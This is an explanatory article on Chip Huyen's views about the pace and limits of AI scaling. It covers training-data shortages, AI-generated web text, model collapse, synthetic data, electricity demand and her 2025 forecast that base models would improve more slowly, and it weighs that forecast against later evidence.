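# Chip Huyen's views on the pace and limits of AI progress

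## Who Chip Huyen is and what scaling means

Chip Huyen is a computer scientist and writer who works on turning AI models into products. Her book *AI Engineering* had the most readers of any title on the O'Reilly learning platform in 2025. Since 2023 she has also commented on how fast AI is likely to advance and what could hold it back. She has warned that developers may run short of training data and electricity, and that AI-generated text is filling the internet. In October 2025 she expected base models, which the first stage of training produces, to improve less sharply than before. She also thinks companies that build on the same models distinguish their products through engineering. All of these claims relate to scaling, which means making models better by using more parameters, training data and computation.

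### Career

Huyen says she grew up in a rice-farming village in Vietnam, and she has published four books of stories in Vietnamese. She graduated from Stanford University, where in 2017 she created a course on TensorFlow, Google's software library for training neural networks. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *What's Left to Build When Software Is Free, with Chip Huyen* (2026), she recalled that when Stanford wanted the course again, a new version of TensorFlow meant she would have had to redo about 80% of the tutorials. She looked for material that changes more slowly and settled on system design. That became a second Stanford course, Machine Learning Systems Design, in 2021, and then her first O'Reilly book, *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022).

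Huyen worked at Netflix, NVIDIA and Snorkel AI. At NVIDIA she was a core developer of NeMo, a generative AI framework, and at Snorkel AI she was a machine learning engineer and open source lead (Snorkel AI, *Chip Huyen*). She then founded Claypot AI with Zhenzhong Xu, a former Netflix engineer. The startup helped companies make predictions from real-time data. SiliconANGLE (2024) gives its founding year as 2021, while FinSMEs' *Voltron Data Acquires Claypot AI* (2024) gives 2022. On January 24, 2024, Voltron Data, a data analytics company, announced its purchase of Claypot for an undisclosed sum.

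Huyen has spread her views on AI progress over blog posts, a book and long interviews:

- April to October 2023: five posts about language models on her blog. In the post of May 2, Huyen (2023) explains how OpenAI trained ChatGPT and raises the prospect of a data shortage. The post of August 16 deals with open research problems.
- December 2024: the book, *AI Engineering* (Huyen, 2024). Her own website dates it 2025.
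- January 2025: two more posts, "Agents" on January 7 and Huyen's "Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications" on January 16, followed on January 21 by an interview about the book, TWIML AI's *AI Engineering Pitfalls with Chip Huyen* (2025).
- October 2025: an interview with Lenny Rachitsky, Lenny's Podcast's *AI Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen (Nvidia, Stanford, Netflix)* (2025), in which she made her forecast about base models.
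- June 9, 2026: episode 999 of the Super Data Science Podcast, with Jon Krohn, where she talked about the speed of new model releases and her growing interest in robots.

### What she can and cannot see

For *AI Engineering*, Huyen interviewed 50 companies about their AI strategies, read more than 100 case studies and examined 205 open-source applications, each with at least 500 stars (users' approval marks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The book's first chapter, *Introduction to Building AI Applications with Foundation Models*, describes this research. In March 2024 she also searched GitHub for all AI-related projects with at least 500 stars and found 920. Her research gives her a broad view of how people use models that others have trained, but it has known biases. Education and writing tools are scarce among the 205 applications, which she cautions reflects how few of them are open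 source, not how popular they are. She told Lenny's Podcast that the executives who come to her tend to be forward-looking, which biases her picture toward organizations that move fast.

She sees much less of the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models. When Rachitsky asked her to explain the stages of training, she said she lacks "full visibility" into what those labs do, then described what she had heard. She opens the book's second chapter, *Understanding Foundation Models*, by saying that the people who know how to train such models well have probably signed confidentiality agreements. So her forecast about base models is an informed outsider's inference, while her remarks about how companies use AI rest largely on direct observation.

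In the notes to the first chapter, Huyen discloses that she advises Convai, which makes AI-driven characters for games, and has invested in Photoroom, a photo-editing company. She cites both in the chapter, Convai for its demos of smart game characters and Photoroom as a successful product that could have been a feature of Google Photos. Both companies sell applications, and her book teaches people to build them, so she stands to gain if the money in AI is in applications. The book may well be the larger interest. She may also have a newer interest in robotics. In June 2026 Krohn described Huyen's work there as "stealth right now".

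### How a language model learns

A language model encodes statistical information about language. Given the words "My favorite color is", it should rate "blue" as much more likely to come next than "car". It reads and writes text in tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 100 tokens come to roughly 75 English words. Splitting "cooking" into "cook" and "ing" lets the model use the meaning of both parts. Splitting words also keeps the vocabulary small (GPT-4 has 100,256 distinct tokens) and helps the model handle made-up words such as "chatgpting".

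Models of the 2010s mostly learned from examples that people had labeled by hand. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed more than a million labeled pictures. Huyen calculates that at five cents a picture, a million labels would cost $50,000, and that going from 1,000 categories to a million would raise the cost to $50 million. Text doesn't need hand labeling, because a model can learn to predict each word from the words before it, and the correct word is already in the text. Researchers call this self-supervision. Huyen's example is the sentence "I love street food.", which yields six training samples.

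| What the model sees | What it must predict |
|---|---|
| start marker | I |
| start marker, I | love |
| start marker, I, love | street |
| start marker, I, love, street | food |
| start marker, I, love, street, food | . |
| start marker, I, love, street, food, . | end marker |

For every row the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The penalty, or loss, depends only on *p*, the probability it gave to the correct token:

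loss = −ln(*p*)

If the model gives "street" a probability of 1% after "I love", the loss is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million in June 2018, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019. When Huyen wrote her book, people in the field considered 100 billion large.

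Pre-training repeats this procedure over a very large body of text to produce the base model. A base model completes text, which is different from answering questions. Given "How to make pizza", it might continue with "for a family of six", further questions, or a recipe, all reasonable completions. Post-training teaches the model to give the recipe.

In her May 2023 post, Huyen described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT. About 40 people wrote some 13,000 pairs of prompts and good responses, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Labelers also ranked responses to the same prompt, since comparing two answers is easier than grading one. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model that scores responses, then used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. By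 October 2025 Huyen was also stressing rewards for answers that a program can check, as with a math problem whose answer has to be 42.

Pre-training took 98% of the computation and data that went into InstructGPT, so Huyen described the later steps as unlocking abilities the base model already had. That figure is for one early model, and she told Lenny's Podcast in 2025 that the split varies widely between labs. Developers outside the labs can train a finished model further for a particular use, which is called finetuning.

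Inference is the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. The model produces its answer one token at a time, so at 10 milliseconds per token, a 100-token answer takes one second. The provider pays for the computation behind every answer, however much it has already spent on training.

### How much data a model needs

Larger models can learn more, but they need more data to do so. Huyen points out that on a small dataset, a smaller model could do as well or better with less computation. The best-known attempt to quantify this relationship came in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that with more computation, parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, as Lockwood summarizes in his notes on scaling laws. Earlier work had suggested spending extra computation mainly on bigger models.

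They supported this by comparing two models trained with about the same computing budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark, according to the online textbook *Foundation Model Engineering*. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became known as the Chinchilla rule.

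Training Chinchilla took about six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and about four to work out how each parameter should change.

- Tokens: 20 × 70 billion = 1.4 trillion
- Operations: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³

The same formula gives about 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, so the two budgets were close. If the number of tokens has to rise in proportion to the number of parameters, computation rises with the square of the model's size, and scaling quickly becomes expensive. A model ten times as large as Chinchilla, with 700 billion parameters, would need 14 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. Huyen estimated in 2023 that a trillion tokens equal about 15 million books. Fourteen trillion would be around 210 million books, which helps explain why she began to worry about the supply of text.

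Developers no longer treat the ratio as a target. The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running it. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on far more data than the rule prescribes, because each answer costs less to produce. According to the online tutorial *Scaling laws*, Meta did this deliberately with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, while the 405-billion-parameter version stayed fairly close to the old ratio.

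### Two consequences of scale

Huyen writes in the first chapter that if she had to describe AI after 2020 in one word, it would be "scale." She says scale has two consequences. Models become capable of more tasks, so people find more uses for them, and training a large model takes data, computing power and specialist staff that only a few organizations can afford. Her examples are corporations such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, the governments of Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and well-funded startups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

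These organizations let others use their models for a fee, which Huyen calls model as a service. A developer's program sends a query to the provider and gets the model's output back, without the developer having to train or host anything. Huyen uses the term AI engineering for building applications on models that someone else has trained. To show how much work this can save, she says that adapting an existing model might take ten examples and a weekend, while building one from scratch might take a million examples and six months.

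In the preface to *AI Engineering*, Huyen recalls that ChatGPT left her disoriented, though its size and capabilities did not surprise her. AI researchers had known for over a decade that bigger models work better, and the 2012 AlexNet paper had said that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve its results. But she had thought that a small gain in model quality might bring a modest increase in applications, and it brought far more.

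## Limits on scaling: training data, AI-generated text and electricity

Near the end of *Modeling*, the section of her book's second chapter that covers model design and size, Huyen argues that scaling faces limits. By her count, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold between 2018 and 2021, from 117 million parameters to 175 billion, and every tenfold increase brought better performance. Another thousandfold increase would produce models with about 100 trillion parameters. Huyen says it is hard to know whether performance would level off before then, but she already sees training data and electricity as obstacles.

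At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need 2 quadrillion tokens. That is 67 times the 30 trillion tokens in RedPajama-v2, an open dataset Huyen describes, which is equivalent to 450 million books. She warns that the high-quality part of the dataset is much smaller. This estimate is rough because researchers worked out the ratio for models that use all their parameters on every token, and some newer designs use only a fraction of them.

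Huyen first made the data argument in her May 2023 post, and she reused some of its sentences in the book. In the post, she noted that companies such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had changed their terms to stop others from automatically copying their pages for training data. In the book, she added figures on how widespread such restrictions are, a discussion of electricity, and research on model collapse. She also narrowed her 2023 claim that proprietary data would be the most feasible source of more training data once public data ran out. In the book, she says this only of human-generated data, which leaves room for AI-generated data.

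### How much human-written text is left

Huyen argues that training datasets are growing much faster than people write new text. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers want so much data because each improvement takes a lot of it. Huyen cites a finding that lowering a language model's loss from about 3.4 to 2.8 takes ten times as much training data. With the lower loss, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 6.1%, up from 3.3%. She adds that anyone switching between the two models would notice the difference.

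Huyen bases her claim that demand for training data is growing faster than supply on work by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In 2024 they estimated that there were around 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3. They projected that if trends continued, developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept giving small models extra data.

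Publishers are also closing off some of that text. Huyen cites research by Shayne Longpre and colleagues on C4, a widely used public dataset of web pages. She reports that over 28% of C4's most critical sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024, and that 45% of C4 is now restricted. The 45% counts sites whose terms of service forbid crawling. The 28% counts sources covered by the files that publishers use to tell crawlers to stay out, and these files fully cover only about 5% of C4's text. Neither kind of restriction removes copies that a lab has already made. The restrictions mainly affect new text, and developers who respect them. Some publishers will also sell access, and Huyen mentions OpenAI's deals with Axel Springer and the Associated Press.

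By October 2025 she was saying that the shortage had largely arrived. She told Lenny's Podcast that developers had "kind of maxed out" internet text and that many were turning to audio and video. Her statement fits the early end of Villalobos and colleagues' range, but it is secondhand, like her other remarks about the frontier labs.

Audio and video could add a great deal of training data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) counts other media along with text and estimates that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The 2 quadrillion tokens for a 100-trillion-parameter model fall inside that range. The range is very wide, partly because it depends on how much a model can learn from a token of video compared with a token of text. The claim that developers will run out of text is therefore narrower and better supported than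 the claim that they will run out of data.

### AI-written pages on the web

AI models now generate much of the text that people add to the web. Huyen's example in the book is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In December 2023, Grok refused a request on the grounds that it would break OpenAI's rules. Some people suspected that its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Igor Babuschkin, one of them, replied that the developers had trained it on web data and that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs." Huyen adds in a footnote that machine translation makes the problem worse, because someone can generate one article and publish it in many languages.

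In the first chapter, which O'Reilly publishes online, Huyen writes that AI is good at producing pages that rank high in search results, so content farms fill junk sites with its output and sell advertising on them. One such site produced 1,200 articles a day in 2023. Unless something curbs this, she writes, the future of internet content will be AI-generated and "pretty bleak." She guesses that people will become so distrustful that they will read only people and brands they trust.

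When Huyen wrote the book, her evidence was anecdotes and counts of junk sites. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) measured more systematically how many sites consist mostly of AI-written pages. Its detector flagged 451 of 10,479 random sites from 2020 to 2025, or 4.3%. The researchers also searched Bing for the titles of 2,000 articles from the how-to site WikiHow. The detector flagged 1,019 of the 10,232 sites they could analyze from the search results, about 10%. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 1,315 sites that dated entirely from before ChatGPT, but that error rate of 1.2% is too low to account for these findings.

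A newer study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), gives a much higher number. It estimates that about one in four pages open to crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%), and it found that the growth of AI text is speeding up. The researchers corrected for the detector's errors and for the makeup of their sample. Without the correction, the results would have shown a substantial amount of AI text from before commercial language models existed.

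The two studies measured different things, so their figures don't show a rise from 4% to 24% in a year. The 2025 researchers counted sites where AI text dominates, and their sample included years before ChatGPT. The 2026 researchers counted single pages, including pages that a person wrote and AI only edited. Both studies still support Huyen's claim that the web is filling quickly with AI text.

The studies offer less evidence on whether the result is bleak, since an AI-edited page can be good. The Bing search offers some evidence for Huyen's view. The flagged sites were often generic blogs with many ads and invented authors, and the researchers found no significant sign that Bing ranked them lower. Bing showed people more AI-written sites than they would find by picking sites at random. If that continues, readers have a reason to rely on names they know, as Huyen guesses they will, but the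 studies didn't measure whether they do.

### Training on the output of older models

Huyen points out that developers who keep using internet data will partly train new models on the output of old ones. She reports that some researchers fear repeated training of this kind makes models forget the original data, a problem known as model collapse. She calls the actual effect "more nuanced."

The best-known experiment is by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. They finetuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

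Chance explains part of this. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a model trained only on those sentences can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare material disappears first, and each generation adds its own errors.

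The experiment depends on throwing away the original data. Even then, adding back 10% of the real text significantly curbed the decline, according to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that data on the web accumulates, so old human text stays available when new AI text arrives. In their tests on small language models and models that generate images and molecules, performance got worse when synthetic data replaced the earlier data and stayed stable when they added it to the earlier data.

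They also worked out the mathematics for a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *E* be the error of a model fitted to real data alone. After *n* generations:

- Replacing the data: error = *n* × *E*
- Adding to the data: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*, which is always below 1.65 × *E*

When data accumulates, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total, so its random errors shift the result by 1/*n* as much and add 1/*n*² as much to the squared error. After ten generations, replacing the data has multiplied the squared error by ten, while accumulating it has multiplied it by at most 1.55.

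*Collapse or Thrive* (2025) confirmed that replacing earlier data leads to collapse and that accumulating it doesn't, even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. But no lab can train on everything that has ever accumulated. The paper also tested this case by letting data accumulate but giving each generation only a fixed-size sample of it. Performance declined, though far more slowly than under replacement. This setup is probably the closest match to a lab that samples blindly from a web where AI text grows faster than the lab's computing budget. A real lab can do better by keeping its older crawls and favoring sources it trusts.

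Training on synthetic data can be more expensive even when it doesn't cause collapse. Yunzhen Feng, a doctoral student at New York University, explains in Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT* (2025) that carelessly mixing real and synthetic data slows the gains from larger models. Developers can reach similar performance, but they need much more data and computation. They can't rely on filtering out AI text, because no detector reliably separates it from human text page by page. There is also little evidence on how collapse affects diversity, as opposed to average error. Diyi Yang of Stanford told Communications of the ACM that researchers have hardly studied this, partly because outsiders can't see how the big models are trained.

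Huyen's position holds up well here. AI-generated text on the web looks like a growing expense for developers, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to ruin their models.

### Huyen's case for synthetic data

Huyen also recommends generating data on purpose, for several reasons she gives in the book's eighth chapter, *Dataset Engineering*. Developers can produce synthetic data in huge quantities and use it to cover rare cases or replace private records such as patients' files. For some tasks, including difficult math problems, AI can produce better examples than people do. Developers can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation.

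Huyen cites AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind model that solves geometry problems and was trained on 100 million synthetic examples. She also cites Llama 3, for which Meta produced 2.7 million synthetic coding examples. A model wrote programming problems, then solutions and tests for them. Software checked the syntax and ran the tests, and the model fixed whatever failed. The model also translated working code into other programming languages.

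The tests matter because they reveal mistakes that a model learning from its own unchecked writing has no way to detect. A program that fails its test is wrong whatever the model predicts, so checking adds information that the model's output didn't contain. Synthetic data is therefore a good answer to the data shortage in code and mathematics, but a much weaker one in history or fiction, where no program can check the work.

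Distillation has a different weakness, which is that it spreads existing abilities better than it extends them. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that Stanford researchers finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and got comparable performance for under $600. Huyen cites later research that found such imitators copy a stronger model's style but struggle with facts and unfamiliar tasks. Training a small model on answers it couldn't have worked out can also teach it to make things up. She mentions an exception, an NVIDIA model that outperformed the smaller model whose output it learned from. But in October 2025 she told Lenny's Podcast that there is "a big step" between imitating a good model and training one.

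She also cautions that developers find it hard to judge the quality of synthetic data automatically and may not know whether the model that produced it was trained on copyrighted text. To guard against collapse, she recommends mixing synthetic data with real data, which is consistent with the experiments.

### Electricity

Huyen writes that data centers use 1% to 2% of the world's electricity, and she cites an estimate that this will reach between 4% and 20% by 2030. Until people find a way to produce more energy, she says, data centers can grow at most 50 times. She doesn't show the calculation, but it appears to start from the higher figure:

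- Starting from 2%: 2% × 50 = 100% of the world's electricity
- Starting from 1%: 1% × 100 = 100% of the world's electricity

Data centers would use all available electricity if they grew to 50 times their present size. Huyen worries that shortages will come much sooner and push up prices.

The calculation assumes, as she makes clear, that the world generates no more electricity than it does now. It also assumes that chips and training methods don't improve. If chips did ten times as much work per unit of electricity, 50 times the power would allow 500 times the computation. The book itself has evidence that training methods improve. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version beat Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. AI can also take a larger share of the electricity data centers already use. So the 50-fold figure limits the size of the industry at today's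 level of generation, but it is a poor guide to how capable models can become.

Data centers once multiplied while their energy use stayed level, because better equipment and the move to cloud services made them more efficient, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. That period has ended, and Brookings describes advanced AI models as a new and fast-growing source of energy use and says the large cloud companies are rushing to build more and bigger data centers. Arman Shehabi, who studies data center energy at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says in DatacenterDynamics' *Don't look to the past for tomorrow's data center efficiencies* that further gains will be harder because operators have already made the easy ones, such as getting rid of idle servers. Huyen also gives a reason to expect rising demand, noting that cutting a model's error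 rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data, computation or energy.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centers would use just under 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, less than the 4% at the bottom of the range in Huyen's book. It estimated that they used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 by 2030. The software vendor OrbDoc's *AI infrastructure energy crisis* gives the same two totals. The increase works out to about 15% a year, and at that rate data centers would take 28 years to grow 50-fold.

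IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the power AI data centers need worldwide could grow by more than 130 gigawatts by 2030. Drawn constantly, 130 gigawatts would come to about 1,140 terawatt-hours a year, more than the IEA projects for all data centers together. IFP compares this with a forecast that American generation will grow by only 30 gigawatts, much of it unavailable for AI. Data centers' share of world electricity is a poor guide to when companies will run short, because a developer needs a great deal of power in one place, or in a few connected places, and may fail to get it even when the world as a whole has plenty.

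Epoch AI's 2024 study is the most useful check on Huyen's argument because the researchers allowed for new power plants, more chip production and training spread across several sites. They concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. According to *Scaling laws*, that jump would be comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and power and chip manufacturing would be the tightest limits. Huyen doesn't list chips among her bottlenecks, and the Epoch AI researchers expected electricity to become a limit before data.

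At the Chinchilla ratio, their figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be enough to train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. That is well short of the 100 trillion parameters in Huyen's thousandfold increase, but it would still take nearly three times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues thought the public had written.

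## The 2025 forecast that base models would improve more slowly

Although Huyen warned about data and electricity, she wrote in the O'Reilly book that AI had moved incredibly fast for a decade and would probably keep moving fast for another. She was advising companies on how to maintain their products, and she listed changes their developers would notice: models could handle longer inputs and gave better answers, faster and at lower cost. A lab can achieve all of this without a much stronger base model, so the book's optimism is compatible with the doubts about base models that she voiced in October 2025.

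### The forecast and her reasons

When Rachitsky asked on Lenny's Podcast how building products would change over the next two or three years, Huyen said she saw merit in the idea that base models would improve more slowly, though she wasn't sure how true it was. She said base models had "probably not quite maxed out," but a "crazily strong" new one was unlikely. OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a big step up from the model before, she noted, but she thought it was debatable whether GPT-5 was another step of that size. She expected improvements in base models to be less "mind-blowing" than they had been over the previous three years.

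GPT-5 is weak evidence for this forecast because OpenAI post-trained the version people use, and a disappointing post-trained model reveals little about its base model. Huyen gave a better reason earlier in the interview. Labs had already used most of the internet's text, and they all pre-train on very similar data, so post-training is where they can still set their models apart.

Huyen expected the larger gains to come from post-training and from building applications, and she was excited about audio and video. Labs were hiring accountants, physicists and lawyers to write post-training tasks and example answers in their own fields. Her example of an unsolved audio problem was the voice assistant. A typical one turns speech into text, generates a written answer and turns that back into speech, and each step adds delay. The assistant also has to distinguish a real interruption from a listener's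 "mm-hmm". She told Lenny's Podcast that a conventional classifier can detect interruptions and that the delay is largely an engineering problem. A voice assistant could therefore improve a great deal without a better base model.

### Do frequent releases hide the progress?

Rachitsky summed up Huyen's point as models maybe getting smarter more slowly. He then offered a counterargument from an earlier guest, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, who had said that people are bad at sensing exponential growth while they are in it, and that labs now release models more often, so each one differs less from the last. Rachitsky said this was "maybe true, maybe not."

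Suppose, for example, that some measure of ability grows 16-fold every year. A lab that releases one model a year will impress people with a 16-fold improvement, while a lab that releases one every three months will only double its previous score each time, even though both are progressing equally fast.

Mann's own argument, in the July 2025 interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), was slightly different. He said that releases had gone from once a year to every one to three months because of better post-training, and that this was distorting people's sense of time. Rachitsky introduced the point about comparing each model with the last one when he paraphrased Mann. Mann added that models already do some tasks perfectly, so a smarter model can't do better on them. He said claims of a plateau come up every six months and have never been true.

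Mann sells models, so he has an interest in saying this. But he also said that labs had needed to move from ordinary pre-training to scaling up reinforcement learning to keep the trend going. This is close to Huyen's position, since both thought the source of the gains was shifting. They disagreed less than their exchange on the podcast suggested.

### Test-time compute

Huyen answered Rachitsky by distinguishing the base model's ability from the performance that users perceive. A lab can divide its limited computation among pre-training, post-training and answering users' questions. The computation used for answering is called test-time compute, and increasing it can improve the answers from the same model.

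Her example was a math problem that the model attempts four times. If three attempts give 42 and one gives 20, the system answers 42. It could also pick the best of the four by some other standard, or the model could write out a longer chain of reasoning before answering. In each case the user gets a better answer, but "the base model itself does not change."

As a rough example, suppose a model solves a problem on 60% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and no two wrong answers are the same. The right answer then wins a vote whenever it comes up at least twice.

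- One attempt: 60%
- Four attempts and a vote: 1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ ≈ 82%
- Four attempts and a program that recognizes the right answer: 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%

Real models gain less from voting because they tend to repeat their mistakes. If a model makes the same error on most attempts, more attempts only make that error more likely to win. Using a program to check answers avoids this problem but, as with synthetic data, is mainly an option in code and mathematics. If the model never finds the right answer, more attempts won't help, so the base model still matters.

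Extra attempts and longer reasoning also take more time and money. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's November 2026 model came first on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, with a score of 65 against a median of 40 for comparable models. The model also generated 275 million tokens, nearly four times the median, and each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. These figures show that the best scores can now depend on a great deal of computation after training, but not how much of the model's lead came from the extra tokens, since it also differs from its rivals in other ways.

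### Her view in mid-2026

In a June 2026 episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, Huyen put more emphasis on how quickly finished models were improving. She said that perhaps every two to three months a new model "blows everything out of the water," and many of the techniques developers use to get around older models' weaknesses stop being relevant. Companies had told her that they also develop their products in cycles of two to three months.

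She had given up finetuning for the same reason. She tried it early on, but models kept getting so much better that she now spends her time on tools and web search instead. Krohn had a similar experience at his former startup, which finetuned a small Llama model for a job that GPT-4 couldn't do in a single query. About six months later, a newer OpenAI model could do all of it.

Huyen's October forecast was about models straight out of pre-training. When she also said that a finetuned model has to keep up with increasingly powerful "base models," she seems to have meant the finished models that companies finetune, so she probably wasn't backing away from her forecast.

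Krohn illustrated the pace with results from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Krohn said that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about eight hours and Anthropic's newer Mythos about 16, and that METR warned it lacked good tests for anything longer. Huyen replied that things were "improving fast." She said that software still has many open problems, but that people are solving them much faster, which has made it harder to predict how long any of them will take.

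A listener asked Huyen when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The term usually means AI that can do roughly everything people can, but Huyen said the answer depends on the definition and gave no date. She mentioned Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, part of which depends on whether AGI exists. She thought Microsoft had already invoked that part, which would mean that AGI had arrived in the legal sense, but she joked that this depends on whose lawyers you ask.

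### Why the physical world is harder

Huyen said the speed of progress in software was leading many people to look at the physical world instead. She thinks software agents and robots have a lot in common, though she said she could be wrong. Both perceive an environment, act on it and get feedback, whether the action is sending a search query or turning a car left.

Software often comes with good documentation that explains what a function does, what it returns and what its error messages mean. But there is no such description of how hard a robot can squeeze something before it breaks. People learn this from years of handling objects. Huyen thinks AI is already good at reasoning, but to plan in the physical world it needs an accurate picture of how that world behaves. Several startups have raised very large sums to build such "world models."

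Huyen also distinguishes between planning an action and carrying it out, a distinction she took from a talk by the chief executive of Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. A robot can correctly decide to walk over and open a door, then trip on a wire after one step. Unitree's robots have performed kung fu by combining about 20 prerecorded movements, and its chief executive expected them to generate arbitrary movements within six months.

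Even a capable robot may need outside help. Huyen described a food delivery robot that had to ask a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing, and said some cities now let robots do this through software. If progress in robotics depends on changing streets and buildings as well as models, it will probably be slower than progress in coding, though she didn't estimate by how much.

### Overall capability since the forecast

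Evidence since Huyen's forecast contradicts the idea that AI as a whole would slow down. Some listeners may have taken her to mean that, and Rachitsky's summary came close to saying it. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

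According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, which happens to be the month of Huyen's forecast. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. But all of these figures are above 1, so none indicates a slowdown. More importantly, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

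METR tentatively put about 80% of the current acceleration down to AI helping with the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so a lab whose staff become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses this formula:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

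Doubling labor alone, whether human or AI, raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both labor and compute doubles it. Both sides agree that progress accelerated but disagree about the cause. The dispute matters to Huyen's argument because, if Tadepalli is right, the pace of progress depends more on chips and is more vulnerable to the electricity shortages Huyen warned about.

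Exam results also show rapid progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) scored 74.2% using tools. Some of the gain may therefore come from what developers put around the model, which is one of the places where Huyen expected improvement. During testing before its release, the model also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a form that software can check.

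Anthropic also reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations. That suggests the gains extend to the physical tasks Huyen considers harder, though doing well on an evaluation is easier than operating on a busy street.

### Base models alone

Huyen actually predicted slower improvement in base models, which is much harder to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers the best evidence on where recent gains have come from. The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: a broad capability index, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seem to have driven the acceleration. Labs use post-training to teach these models to work through a problem at length before answering, so the models also rely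 on test-time compute.

This fits Huyen's expectation about where improvement would come from, but it doesn't show that base models' improvement slowed. They could have kept improving at their old rate while reasoning added further gains.

Outsiders also cannot infer how much a base model has improved from the scores of finished models. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem on 1% of attempts and its successor on 3%. With 100 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the first system succeeds 63% of the time and the second 95%. Users would see a large improvement, but it would be unclear whether to credit the base model, whose success rate tripled, or the 100 attempts that made the difference visible.

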